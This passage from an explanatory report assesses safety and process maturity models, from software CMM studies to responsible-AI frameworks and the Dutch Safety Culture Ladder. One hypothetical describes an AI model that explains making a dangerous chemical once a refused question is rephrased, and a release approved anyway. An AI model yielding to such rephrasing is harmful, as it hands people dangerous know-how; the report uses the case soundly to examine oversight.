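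*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) is the most detailed study, and followed one organisation for twenty years as it moved from stage 1 to stage 5. It analysed 7,545 defects in an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code to test whether better processes prevented serious failures or only cleaned up trivial ones. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or stopped it doing something essential, and both the developer and the customer checked the classification.

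The table shows their estimates of the percentage of defects found before delivery that were severe.

| Type of project | At stage 1 | At stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More complex than average | 66 | 45 |
| Less complex than average | 61 | 60 |
| Larger than average | 69 | 44 |
| Clearer requirements than average | 64 | 47 |

For an average project, each additional stage was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the severe share of defects found before delivery, and about 14 points in the severe share of those found once the system was in use. The severe share can fall while the number of severe defects rises, if trivial defects rise faster. Harter and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that the total number of defects also falls. If the total fell from 100 to 50 on a complex project, the number of severe ones would fall from about 66 to 23.

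Following one system avoids the mix of industries that complicates DuPont's data. But over twenty years, as an organisation's stage changes, its tools also improve, and its staff and customer get to know the system. Harter and colleagues found no significant effect of team experience or turnover, but their equations did not include the year. The organisation did slip from stage 3 to stage 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, which helps separate the effect of stage from that of time, and the share of defects that were severe was generally higher when the stage was lower. The defects also came from a limited number of projects, so they carry less information than 7,545 independent cases would. This matters most for the result on defects found before delivery, which was only modestly significant (p = 0.03).

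When the customer's requirements were ambiguous, mature processes made little difference to the severity of defects found before delivery. A team can follow every procedure and still build the wrong product if it doesn't know what the customer needs.

Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four organisations, all at the top stage. They found that most factors researchers had expected to affect effort, quality and development time had less influence there. This fits the idea that mature processes make results more predictable. But a sample this small could easily miss real effects, and the study had no projects at lower stages for comparison.

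Overall, the software evidence supports the outcome claim better than anything DuPont or the Manchester team published. But it concerns software quality, and its strongest parts come from single companies.

### Bach's objection

In *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994), James Bach, a process specialist who had worked at the software company Borland, argued that the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) was a mythology. His main evidence was a group of successful companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Lotus, that would probably be at stage 1 because they rarely managed their requirements formally enough for stage 2. IBM, which reportedly scored high, had botched an air traffic control project for the US government.

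Bill Curtis, one of the model's creators, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that most of the personal computer software companies that advertised in 1983 and 1984 had since disappeared, and that the survivors were notorious for late and defective products. He added that one large company promised only that its software would work substantially as described for 90 days. Curtis is right that making money is different from making reliable software, because a company can profit from buggy programs if its competitors' programs are no better. But the company failures prove little, because Curtis did not show that companies at higher stages survived more often.

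Curtis replied that IBM's own officials blamed the trouble on bypassing the company's standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. This defends the processes but undermines the rating, because Paulk and colleagues had argued that the foundations laid at each stage keep processes working under stress. If a highly rated organisation drops its processes when a customer sets an impossible deadline, its stage is a poor guide to how it will act under pressure.

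Bach also complained that the model was based on the experience of knowledgeable people rather than on theory, and that other knowledgeable people could produce a different model with an equal claim to be right. Curtis replied that people cannot improve a process until they can repeat it. A golf instructor can't correct a swing that is different every time. This principle is sensible and explains why stage 2 comes early, but it does little to explain why the other 12 areas belong where they are. Bach pointed out that Borland's teams reviewed their finished projects to learn from mistakes, which looks like the defect prevention the model places at stage 5.

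*An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes an earlier stage model in computing, which Richard Nolan published in 1973. Nolan used the budgets of three firms to infer four stages in how companies manage their information systems. Textbooks adopted the model, but later studies failed to confirm most of its testable predictions, partly because the signs of maturity did not reliably increase together. El Emam and Goldenson think the evidence on software assessments is much better. They conclude that the assessments can be an effective tool for improvement, which is a weaker claim than that the five stages are real.

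Both sides agreed that the evidence in 1994 was incomplete. Bach wanted a comparison with other methods, since case reports might show only that people who work together on a problem tend to make progress. Curtis said the institute would like to run a controlled experiment but had found few volunteers for the control group. A large company could have provided one by introducing the model in some divisions a year or two before others, choosing the order at random.

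The two also agreed about what Bach called "level envy", in which companies pursue a higher rating instead of better work. Curtis had heard executives promise "Level 5 by 1995!" and said that everyone then has an interest in getting the rating, so nobody wants to discover problems and the assessment turns into an audit with prepared answers. The institute therefore trained evaluators of bidders to compare strengths and weaknesses without assigning a level.

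By 1999 Bach had come to accept the model as a useful list of issues, but he still rejected it as a philosophy of good engineering. An article he introduced (Bach, 1997) suggests how the model might be used as a list. It describes how Judy Bamberger, who had helped write the original model, applied it while ignoring its stages and ratings.

### Maturity models for responsible AI

Companies use "responsible AI" as a broad name for their work on fairness, privacy, safety and accountability in AI systems. Several organisations have drawn up maturity models for it, most of which rate each dimension separately.

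Microsoft researchers published the *Responsible AI Maturity Model* in 2023. They drew its 24 dimensions from interviews and focus groups with more than 90 AI practitioners and specialists in responsible AI. The dimensions fall into three groups: the organisation's foundations, such as leadership and policy; how teams approach the work; and practices such as identifying, measuring and reducing risks. Each dimension has five stages, called latent, emerging, developing, realising and leading. The model is mainly a self-assessment tool for organisations. It covers attitudes as well as processes, including whether teams value responsible AI.

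As with the Hudson–Parker ladder, the interviews can't show that the five stages exist or that a company at the "leading" stage releases safer products than one at "developing".

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Evaluators score statements about a company's activities from 1 to 5, based on how robust the activities are, how much of the recommended work they cover, and how wide a range of people contributes to them. This approach is closer to the Capability Maturity Model, because an evaluator can ask for evidence of each activity. But the statements depend on NIST's recommendations, so a company could score well and still be exposed to a risk that the framework covers only lightly.

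In 2025 OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on software security, released its *AI Maturity Assessment*. It adapts OWASP's older maturity model, which was designed for secure software, and has three stages in each of eight areas, including governance, data management, privacy and operations. Because the stages come from software security, using them for AI assumes that they transfer to that field.

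No one has tested these models the way software engineers eventually tested theirs. None of the three came with evidence that independent assessors would give a company the same scores, or that companies with higher scores cause less harm. Harm from AI is harder to count than software defects, but developers could borrow the method of Harter and colleagues. They could classify the safety problems found in each AI system by severity, record whether staff found them before or after release, and check whether the share of severe problems falls as the company's scores rise.

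The finding on ambiguous requirements is a reason for caution in applying maturity models to AI. Developers of general-purpose AI models often have to decide what counts as safe enough while building them, whereas the customer for an inventory system can usually say what a correct stock count is. If the software result carries over, which nobody has shown, mature processes would help most with well-defined problems, such as leaks of personal data, and least with vaguely defined ones.

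### When every document is in order

A company may document every process and still ignore bad news. Suppose testers at an AI developer find, a week before release, that their model will explain how to make a dangerous chemical if a user rephrases a refused question. The company's procedure requires a written report, a review meeting and a director's signature. All three steps are completed, but the director signs because the launch date is fixed. An assessor who checked the records would find that everyone had followed the process.

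Bach described how such a gap can develop when a company makes its processes official. Staff may end up with a simplified public process for show and a richer private one that they use. An assessor who checks only that a process exists, as the auditors of La Porte's gas detectors did, will miss the difference.

Defenders of the process view can attribute this to poor assessment rather than a flaw in the approach. The Capability Maturity Model calls for interviews as well as documents, and requires a company to verify that staff carry out the activities. But checking that a review took place is easier than checking that it could have changed the decision. The process area that most directly requires staff to find and remove the causes of defects is at stage 5, which few companies had reached.

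An assessor could do better by starting with the reviews that found serious problems. If a developer held 40 safety reviews in a year and six of them found a serious problem, the assessor could check what changed after each of those six. A delayed release or a withdrawn feature would be good evidence that managers listen. The quality of the paperwork would hardly matter if all six products were released unchanged and on time.

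Even this check covers only the problems that somebody wrote down. A tester who expects managers to ignore a report may not write one, and the assessor would then have to learn about the problem in conversation. Goldenson and Herbsleb's survey also suggests that processes depend on how people treat one another. Three-quarters of respondents who reported little or no success in acting on their assessment said that organisational politics were common, compared with about a quarter of those who reported marked success.

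## The case against linear maturity

Critics of maturity models think that pressures such as deadlines keep changing how safe an organisation is, and that a ladder of stages leaves these pressures out. For example, a director with a launch date to meet might approve an AI model despite the testers' report. A director who cared more about safety might do the same under enough pressure.

### How organisations drift towards accidents

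Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as taking place inside three boundaries. The company fails if costs rise too far, people will not accept the work if the workload rises too far, and there is an accident if the work becomes too unsafe. Managers press for lower costs, and staff look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both tend to move the work closer to an accident, even if nobody decides to take a bigger risk.

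One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, lorry companies routinely exceeded their loads, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Operations managers moved it to Zeebrugge, where docking required a different procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. Each department was trying to run its own part of the business cheaply, and none could easily see how its decisions combined with the others'.

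Layers of protection can hide the drift, because dropping one of them usually has no visible effect. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a week at a plant, and three independent checks each miss one fault in ten. The plant can expect an accident about once every 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. If busy staff stop doing one of the checks, the risk rises tenfold, but the plant still has a 59 per cent chance of getting through the next year without an accident. By then, staff may well regard the check as a waste of time.

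In Rasmussen's account, campaigns for a better safety culture counter the drift only while they continue. A company would therefore need constant effort just to stay at its stage. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary of safe work lies and let them practise working near it. He also thought that researchers had to study this separately for each type of hazard, which counts against using the same set of stages in different industries.

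Rasmussen drew much of this from accident reports, which leave out companies that faced the same pressure and stayed safe. Managers at those companies may have resisted the drift, and the ladder could help explain how. In *Risk and profitability*, Hudson compares business to a bull's-eye, with safe but less profitable work in the middle and higher profits near a dangerous edge. Hudson argues that companies at the top two stages can work near the edge because they know where it is and have processes that keep them from crossing it. If so, a company's stage would describe how well it resists drift, and the two accounts would be compatible.

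### Safety-I and Safety-II

If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators usually study the failure and ignore the other 9,999. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this approach Safety-I. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) argues that hospitals should pay more attention to Safety-II, which treats safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions.

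| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right |
| People | They are a hazard, because they vary most | They are a resource, because they can adapt |
| Investigators | They look for the cause of the failure | They find out how the work usually succeeds, then why it failed this time |
| Managers | They remove causes and add barriers | They support everyday work and prepare for surprises |

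Managers who design a job imagine it under normal conditions, but the people who do it cope with whatever happens that day. Hollnagel and his co-authors call the two versions "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done". A doctor who applied every page of a 50-page guideline to each patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. Rasmussen made a similar point about civil servants, who can go on strike by following all their rules.

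On this view, the adjustments that usually make work succeed sometimes combine to cause an accident, so managers can't make work safe just by holding people to the plan. Hudson would agree, since in his model the calculative company's mistake is to trust its systems too much. But Hollnagel and colleagues also treat safety culture as another cause for investigators to find, after technical faults and human error. If they are right, classing a company as reactive after an accident does little to explain what its staff did on the days when nothing went wrong.

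Their argument has less force in some of the industries that use maturity models. They accept that staff need to make only small adjustments in well-engineered systems, such as those in aviation, mining and manufacturing. They also recommend combining Safety-II with existing methods. The engineer Nancy Leveson disputes their starting point. In *Safety III* (2020), she writes that she does not recognise Hollnagel's description of Safety-I from her 40 years in safety engineering.

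### A fixed stage in changing conditions

If safety depends on how people cope with conditions, and conditions can change between one shift and the next, a stage assigned in March may be wrong by June. Goncalves Filho and Waterson argue that maturity models imply steady progress towards an ideal state. They call this view "Whig-like", after the kind of history that presents the past as an inevitable advance towards liberty. They write that employees' beliefs about safety can strengthen, fade or relapse over short periods, and that safety itself varies with workload, resources and policy.

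A hospital ward may discuss every mistake when five nurses are on duty but may not have time to report any when there are only two. An assessor might rate the ward proactive in a quiet week and reactive during a flu outbreak.

Defenders of staged models can reply that a stage describes how a ward usually works, just as a careful driver may sometimes drive badly when tired. A proactive ward should also cope better with a shortage of nurses, because its managers would see the shortage coming and postpone some admissions. This reply is reasonable but should be tested, which assessors could do by rating the same wards in quiet and busy weeks. If the ratings differed more between weeks than between wards, it would make little sense to give each ward a fixed stage.

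### One stage for groups that disagree

Departments have different work and goals, so they often disagree about which risks matter and how much production to give up for safety. Most definitions of safety culture nevertheless assume that people share the same values. In *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues (2014) conclude that the concept silences important conflicts. They describe Hudson's five stages and the IAEA's three stages as "stereotypes" that people use to compare organisations.

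A study by Richter and Koch found three distinct cultures among the members of one organisation. Its managers stressed machining time and waste on some occasions and safety on others. Rating the organisation at a single stage would not have shown those managers that they were sending mixed messages. According to Goncalves Filho and Waterson, the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen found a related problem on an offshore platform, where qualitative and quantitative methods gave dramatically different descriptions of the same safety culture.

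Power makes the disagreements harder to resolve. *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research* traces part of this debate to a 2009 article by Antonsen. If a ward manager and a night nurse rate their ward differently, the manager usually decides which rating goes in the report. Some safety programmes are designed to change this. Dekker and Nyce (2014) give the example of crew resource management, training for flight crews and hospital teams that is meant to shift some decision-making power to junior staff.

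Assessors can meet much of this objection by rating each group separately and comparing the results, as the Manchester workshops do. But a company that does this no longer has a single stage to report. It also can't assume that agreement between groups is an improvement, since operators and maintenance staff who see a machine differently may notice different faults. The critics have not shown that ladders do harm in practice. Henriqson and colleagues analysed how researchers and institutions write about safety culture, and did not compare sites that use a ladder with sites that don't.

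### What would move an organisation up?

Anyone who claims that organisations progress through stages should be able to explain what moves them. Goncalves Filho and Waterson found few attempts to do so in the studies they reviewed. They argue that maturity models imply a mechanism of improvement, and that this is hard to justify without a theory. Rasmussen, by contrast, identified the pressures that make organisations less safe, so the critics' explanation of decline is better than most models' explanation of progress.

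Hudson and the IAEA have both proposed mechanisms for moving between stages. Hudson borrowed 14 steps from research on addiction, and the IAEA used a learning cycle. In the talk published by the CAUL OER Collective, Hudson adds a simpler sequence, in which a company puts a safety system in place, operates it, makes it effective, and finally makes it permanent. Each of these changes takes the company up one stage.

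Hudson's examples make the sequence easy to check. One country's aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system that received two reports in its first year. The system was in place and passed its audit, but it was hardly in operation. On the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010, about 110 staff submitted more than 100 safety cards a day. That system was in operation, but it did not prevent the disaster.

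Hudson says that a company leaves the pathological stage most often because of a disaster, but sometimes because of a strict regulator or market pressure. Senior managers then have to make everyone use the systems until it becomes a habit, which probably takes at least two years.

This tells managers what to do but doesn't explain why some companies do it and others stall. It is also partly circular, because Hudson describes a proactive company as one whose systems are effective, so making them effective cannot cause it to become proactive. Ambition cannot be the missing cause either. Hudson has met many people who want their company to climb the ladder and none who want it to go down, yet few companies reach the top. Rasmussen's account fits this pattern because drift can happen without anyone wanting it. Long-term studies, which the safety scientist Andrew Hale called for in 2006, could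 show what the companies that climb have in common.

### Gaming and complacency

The "level envy" that Bach saw in software companies can also affect safety ratings, because choosing a more favourable description of a plant is much easier than changing how it works. Steijn (2024) notes that companies use maturity models as benchmarks, although the ladder's developers did not originally intend it as an assessment tool. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn that organisations may game their scores in league tables, but their only source is a personal communication from a colleague.

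Hudson has seen groups of workers use culture surveys to send managers a message about industrial relations. He also came to believe that people's ratings on the ladder reflected their self-esteem and hopes as well as the facts. Rewards can also distort behaviour. Henriqson and colleagues cite research by David Collinson on North Sea oil installations, where linking safety to performance assessments often led supervisors to blame and penalise individuals. This undermined the company's policy of open communication, and safety incentives discouraged reporting.

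Even an honest high score can lead to the kind of overconfidence that INSAG described. In Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Hudson says managers who have achieved large improvements often "take their eyes off the ball" and cut back their efforts, which he regards as a return to reactive behaviour. He gives the example of the Nut Island sewage works in Massachusetts, which was so successful that senior managers stopped paying attention to it. It ended up pumping raw sewage into the sea off Boston.

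Other measures have the same weaknesses. Staff can hide injuries as easily as they can inflate a rating, and a year without accidents can make them complacent even if the company doesn't use a maturity ladder. Nut Island's trouble came from success and neglect, and Hudson's account does not mention a score. The ladder also includes a safeguard. A generative company, which is at the top stage, is supposed to feel "chronic unease" about its success, so there is reason to doubt the rating of a company that advertises having reached that stage.

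This was why Hudson began asking people for the culture they aspire to. They now start by choosing descriptions that their organisation could reasonably match in 24 months. Nearly everyone picks a single description for each dimension, where people used to waver between two. The group then works on whichever gaps between the present and this target it has the best chance of closing. Because people state their hopes separately, those hopes are less likely to distort their rating of the present. This approach won't help much if a client is going to see the score.

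### Snakes and footprints

In Hudson's version of the ladder, organisations can slide down as well as climb up. Safe Work Australia, the national agency that published his talks, sums up his view of culture as a game of snakes and ladders. A takeover can cause a slide. A foreign company bought a very advanced Australian coal mine and told it to adopt the owner's processes, which had produced worse results elsewhere, but the miners quietly kept using their own.

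Hudson tells this as a story about a strong culture that survived, but it also supports the critics. An auditor who read the new owner's procedures would have learned little about how the miners worked, and assigning the whole company a single maturity stage would have hidden the conflict between the mine and its owner.

The criticism that the ladder assumes steady progress applies to models that describe only how organisations advance, but not to those that also describe how they fall back. Hudson says that an organisation can drop from the top right down to the bottom, so the order of the stages applies only to climbing.

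Hudson describes an organisation's position as a footprint. A typical company has its heel at the reactive stage, most of its weight at calculative and its toes at proactive. A company that is calculative on all 18 dimensions has the same average as one that is reactive on six, calculative on six and proactive on six, but the footprint shows the second company's serious weaknesses. This answers much of the objection that a single stage hides differences, although assessors would need a separate footprint for each group to show where people disagree. The footprint neither explains why companies move up the stages nor stops them inflating their ratings.

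The footprint also weakens the claim that the stages are distinct. Hudson now says that they are "not really discrete points" but clusters of attributes. With five stages and 18 dimensions, there are about 3.8 trillion possible profiles. The clusters are real only if most companies fall into a small number of these profiles, and the interviews behind the ladder could not show that they do. If companies are scattered across the profiles, the stages are only convenient labels.

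If a company can be at several stages at once and move in either direction, it is also harder to define what progressing in order would mean, as with the IAEA's overlapping stages. Very few observations would then be evidence against the staged model.

### A grid instead of a ladder

Hollnagel is also a leading figure in resilience engineering, which Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, treats as the same movement as Safety-II under a different name. His Resilience Assessment Grid rates four abilities. For a hospital that depends on its computers, assessors might ask:

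- **Responding.** Can staff keep treating patients if the computers fail?
- **Monitoring.** Would anyone notice that the system was becoming less reliable?
- **Learning.** After a failure, do staff find out what worked as well as what didn't?
- **Anticipating.** Has anyone considered what could go wrong when the hospital replaces the system?

Assessors rate each of the four abilities separately and plot the results on a chart. Hollnagel (2010) adds that an organisation that lacks any one of them is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others. This rule is as strict as the Capability Maturity Model, in which failing one process area keeps a company at a lower stage. But the abilities are not a sequence, so Hollnagel does not have to explain why organisations would develop them in order.

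The grid shares some of the ladder's other problems. *RAG*, a chapter of the book *Safety-II in Practice*, accepts that the result is a snapshot, so it can go out of date as quickly as a stage. The chapter also tells users to rewrite the questions for their own organisation. *Using the resilience assessment grid*, which presents a version for hospitals, calls the original questions high level and abstract. Rewritten questions should suit the work better, but they make it hard to compare hospitals. Staff can also inflate their answers, as they can on the ladder.

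The grid is also hard to test. An earlier account, also called *RAG*, argues that resilience is something a system does rather than something it has, so counting accidents cannot measure it. Supporters of the grid therefore need to test it against another outcome. A hospital could rate several wards and then time how long each takes to return to normal after the next computer failure. If the higher-rated wards did not recover faster, the grid would be no better supported than the ladder.

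Some designers of maturity models have already renamed the top stage "sustainable", "leader" or "world-class", according to Goncalves Filho and Waterson, and others could make resilience the top stage. But that would not show that an organisation has to pass through the lower stages to become resilient. A field hospital, for example, may cope very well with surprises while having few of the systems that define the calculative stage.

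## Can an organisation's stage be measured?

Assessors collect evidence about how people in an organisation treat safety, then use it to assign the organisation a stage. Both steps involve choices, so two competent teams could assess the same refinery in the same week and assign it different stages without either making an obvious mistake.

### Ways of collecting the evidence

Questionnaires are the most common method. Of the 41 publications that Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed, 16 applied a maturity model with a questionnaire, 7 used interviews, and only one relied partly on watching people work. A questionnaire is cheap and can reach every shift, but respondents have to interpret the questions on their own. In Tampere University's *Safety culture maturity model* (2021), each question comes with four descriptions, from undeveloped to sophisticated, and respondents may choose a higher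 one only if everything in the lower ones is also true of their organisation. This should discourage flattering answers if respondents check the lower descriptions first.

In an interview, an assessor can ask for evidence. If an operator says managers listen, the assessor can ask what happened to the operator's last report. But interviews take time, so assessors hear from fewer people, and two interviewers may draw different conclusions from the same answer. In a workshop, staff choose the descriptions together, and some may defer to their manager. In an audit, outsiders read documents, interview staff and visit workplaces, but staff usually know the auditors are coming.

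These methods can give different results. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes how the consultancy DNV assessed Norway's national rail administration in 2010. The questionnaire answers differed from the interviews, and Rolfsen, a DNV consultant, concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough. The US National Academies found no agreed best way to assess safety culture and recommended that companies combine several methods. Combining methods helps a company understand itself, but a company that needs a single stage still has to decide what to do when its survey points to proactive and its interviews point to reactive.

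### Turning scores into a stage

Suppose assessors rate a chemical plant on five dimensions of the Hudson–Parker ladder, from 1 (pathological) to 5 (generative). The plant scores 2 for both accident investigation and treatment of contractors, 4 for both communication and training, and 5 for audits. Its overall stage depends on how the assessors combine these scores.

| Rule | Working | Overall stage |
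|---|---|---|
| Average, rounded | 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 | Calculative |
| Lowest score | 2 | Reactive |
| Middle score (median) | 2, 2, **4**, 4, 5 | Proactive |
| Most common score | 2 and 4 tie | Reactive or proactive |

The average puts the plant at calculative, although none of its five dimensions is at that stage. A consultant who relied on the average might advise the managers on how to move beyond a calculative culture, when their most urgent problem is that they blame workers for accidents. A small change in one score can also change the plant's stage. If one assessor raised training from 4 to 5, the average would rise to 3.6 and the plant would be rated proactive.

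Taking the lowest score makes sense if one serious weakness can cause a disaster, and taking the median makes sense if a single unusual score should not decide the result. The average uses all the information, but it assumes that the stages are evenly spaced, which nobody has shown. Moving from pathological to reactive would have to be as large an improvement as moving from proactive to generative.

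Assessors use several of these rules. Curti and colleagues found four studies that divided the range of average scores into intervals, one for each stage. A study of Iranian drilling companies used the stage that participants chose most often, and in other studies assessors judged which description fit the evidence. RSSB derives one overall level for a railway company from 11 components, such as training and the influence of workmates. Two companies that both call themselves "proactive" may therefore have been rated by different rules. Reporting the score for every dimension avoids this problem, but clients and regulators who want a simple ranking may find a list of scores less convenient.

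### How often anyone has checked

Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications on safety culture maturity models. Of these, 33 mainly developed or adapted a model, two mainly tested reliability and two mainly tested validity. When minor tests are included, 11 of the 41 checked reliability, and 18 reported no test of reliability or validity.

Fourteen publications checked whether the descriptions looked right to experts or employees and covered the subject properly. This is useful, but people can agree that a description of a reactive company is realistic and still disagree about whether their own company fits it. Four publications checked whether a model's results matched those of a similar measure, and two checked whether they differed from the results of measures of something else. Only one publication, a 2007 project by Mark Fleming for the oil and gas industry, reported reliability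 and all four kinds of validity. It was also the only one the review lists as using agreement between raters to evaluate its model.

The newer studies are not much better. Curti and colleagues reviewed 17 studies published from 2021 onwards, which introduced 12 new or adapted models. Five of the models were tested for reliability, and two, one for Indonesian hospitals and one for Indonesian coal power plants, were also tested for validity. Both validity tests used factor analysis, which checks whether answers group together as the designers expected. This is useful evidence about the questionnaire, but it does not show that a hospital rated proactive would look proactive to someone who spent a week there.

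The reliability tests are also weaker than they sound. Many used a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different questions in a survey. When the questions have similar spreads of answers, it is approximately:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. A survey of 20 questions with an average correlation of only 0.2 has an alpha of 4 ÷ 4.8, or 0.83, which researchers usually consider good. But alpha does not measure whether a second team would give the same company the same stage. On every question, day-shift workers might rate a plant highly while night-shift workers rate it poorly. Alpha would be high, but the plant's stage would depend on which shift the assessors surveyed.

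Curti and colleagues list reliability tests for the 12 models, but none of those tests compared independent raters. The reviewers suggest that organisations can still use an untested model to follow the same production unit over time. That is safer than comparing different companies, since a questionnaire that scores a unit too high this year will probably do the same next year. But if random error is large, a unit's measured stage can rise when nothing in the unit has changed.

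There may be so little testing partly because few customers want it. Steijn, van der Beek and Groeneweg (2024), in *Building bridges between safety culture science and practice*, interviewed six Dutch consultants and five scientists who work on safety culture. None described going back to measure the effects of a change programme, and in a few cases clients had not asked for a follow-up or would not pay for one. The scientists usually stopped once they had described the culture. They needed the consultants' access to companies, and the consultants needed their knowledge of how to test a measure.

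### Do employees see five stages?

Hudson and colleagues, who developed the ladder, tested part of it. They split oil executives' detailed descriptions of each stage into separate statements and put these in a questionnaire for employees. They then used principal components analysis, a technique that finds which answers rise and fall together. If employees see five distinct stages, the statements from each stage's description should tend to form a separate group.

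The results partly supported the distinctions between the five stages. The statements within each stage were generally consistent with one another. But participants also tended to associate all the desirable features of a safety culture with one another, and all the undesirable features with one another.

This pattern fits the ladder, since a company near the top should have many good features and few bad ones. It also fits a simpler explanation: employees form a general opinion of their company and answer most questions in line with it. If so, a questionnaire could separate good companies from bad ones but not calculative companies from proactive ones. It would still help a manager choose which of ten sites to visit first, but it would not justify awarding a contract to a company rated proactive over one rated calculative.

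Neighbouring stages should have some features in common, so nobody should expect five perfectly separate groups. A stronger test would be whether employees of the same company choose the same stage, and whether different companies get different ones. Hudson and colleagues themselves called for more research on whether the framework is appropriate and has a sound theoretical basis.

### A survey and a blowout on the same platform

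In 2003 researchers surveyed the safety culture of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. The next year the platform had a very serious gas blowout, which two investigations examined. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey results with the investigators' reports. According to Goncalves Filho and Waterson, the mismatch led Antonsen to doubt whether such assessments can predict anything.

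The comparison covers only one platform and does not show which description was right. The investigators were looking for the causes of a blowout, so they had reason to notice poor planning and give less attention to what the crew did well. The culture may also have changed between the survey and the accident.

This is still a serious warning, because a company with only the survey could have believed its culture was good. The survey recorded what the crew said about safety, while the investigators examined how people had planned and carried out a particular job. Workers can truthfully say that their colleagues care about safety without knowing that an engineer has left a hazard out of a plan. In a better comparison, interviewers and observers would study the platform at the time of the survey, before anyone knew whether there would be an accident.

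### Certificates that win contracts

A poor measurement does more harm when money depends on it. In the Netherlands, the rail network company ProRail worked with contractors, engineering firms and researchers to turn the Hudson–Parker ladder into a certification scheme, which it began using in 2012. The national standards body, NEN, took over the scheme in 2016 and opened it to all industries. NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder Manual* (2023) explains that clients can make a certificate a minimum requirement for bidders or give credit for it when choosing between bids.

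The scheme has five steps that correspond to the ladder's five stages. Auditors assess 18 characteristics, such as how a company treats contractors and follows up incidents, using 174 criteria worth 18,000 points. They give full marks for a criterion the company meets completely, 80 per cent for one it largely meets, 40 per cent for one it partly meets and nothing for one it doesn't meet. Some criteria allow only yes or no.

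To reach step 3, a company needs at least 80 per cent of the 7,850 points available up to that step, or 6,280. It also needs at least 70 per cent in each of six broad areas. Combining an overall threshold with a minimum for each area is sensible, because strong leadership scores then cannot make up for a very poor result on incidents and communication. But strong scores can still hide weaknesses within the same area. The area covering incidents and communication has 1,650 points up to step 3. A company could score zero on four 100-point criteria there, keep 76 per cent of the area's points and still get its certificate if it did well enough elsewhere.

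Small differences in judgment can also decide the result. If auditors graded every criterion up to step 3 on the four-point scale and found that a company largely met each one, the company would score exactly 80 per cent and pass. If they changed one "largely" to "partly", it would fail.

In a company with M workers, NEN requires auditors to interview at least 0.6 × √M management and support staff and 1.2 × √M operational workers. A company with 400 workers therefore needs at least 12 interviews with management and support staff and 24 with operational workers. At step 3, the audit takes 13.5 working days, shared between the auditors.

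A random sample of 24 workers is enough to detect a widespread problem. If one worker in five were afraid to report mistakes, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, although that person might not admit it to an auditor. A local problem is easier to miss. If a single ten-person crew were affected, the auditors would be slightly more likely than not to interview nobody from it.

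Certificates last three years. The standard version goes up to step 4 and requires a full audit in the first year, followed by two smaller ones, each at least 40 per cent of the size of the first. A stricter version requires a full audit every year and is the only route to step 5. A lighter statement goes no higher than step 3, and an approved self-assessment gives no step. A client who sees a company's name in the register should check which of these it holds.

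### What an auditor may not see

*Ladder tegen het licht* (2021), an article in the Dutch workplace safety magazine *Arbo*, examines the scheme critically. Robert Jan de Boer, a professor of safety management, and Dolf van der Beek, of the research institute TNO, wrote it for companies that had little choice about joining. Clients including ProRail and the electricity grid operator TenneT required certificates, and signatories to a construction industry code were due to follow in 2022.

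De Boer and van der Beek argue that auditors and managers often cannot see the gap between a company's paperwork and its practice. Hollnagel and colleagues describe much the same gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Managers and safety staff keep telling workers to follow the rules, so workers become skilled at hiding how they improvise when tools or time run short, and the company may find out only after an accident.

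For example, a track crew's procedure might require a second person to check each isolation switch. When the crew is one person short, the same worker checks the switch twice and signs both boxes. An auditor would find a complete form and, on a day with a full crew, would see two people do the check correctly. Only a worker who trusted the auditor would mention what happens when the crew is short.

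De Boer and van der Beek add that rating a company at a single step hides differences between departments, that behaviour on the day of an audit may not be typical, and that auditors have trouble judging vague qualities such as the "chronic unease" expected at the top step. They also think the criteria focus too much on individual behaviour and too little on how a company is organised. They still credit the scheme with generally making companies more aware of safety, particularly at the lower steps.

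NEN has a reasonable answer to some of this. Its scheme supplements audits of management systems, and it tells auditors to look at how and why people do things rather than at whether a document exists. Auditors must visit work sites and speak to people at all levels. They must not have worked for the company, or advised it on management systems, in the previous two years. According to Arbo, they also consider how a company reacts when they find a departure from the rules, and whether its managers deny the problem or try to solve it.

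From step 4 upwards, every audit includes at least one "unannounced" visit; at step 3, the company can decline such a visit. The company lists the projects under way during the audit, and the auditor chooses one on the day. Managers know a visit is coming but not where, so preparing for it is easy with two projects but hard with 25. Scores from these visits count towards the total, but a company cannot lose its certificate because of a bad visit alone.

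These rules make the audit more thorough than a survey, but workers still have a reason to hide things. A worwho tells an auditor about the switch may lose the company a contract, and perhaps lose colleagues their jobs. De Boer and van der Beek suggest that managers, without mentioning procedures, ask staff when a task is difficult, what they do when tools are missing and where they waste time. These are good questions, and an auditor could ask them too, but staff will probably answer more frankly when no certificate depends on what they say.

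### A test with independent teams

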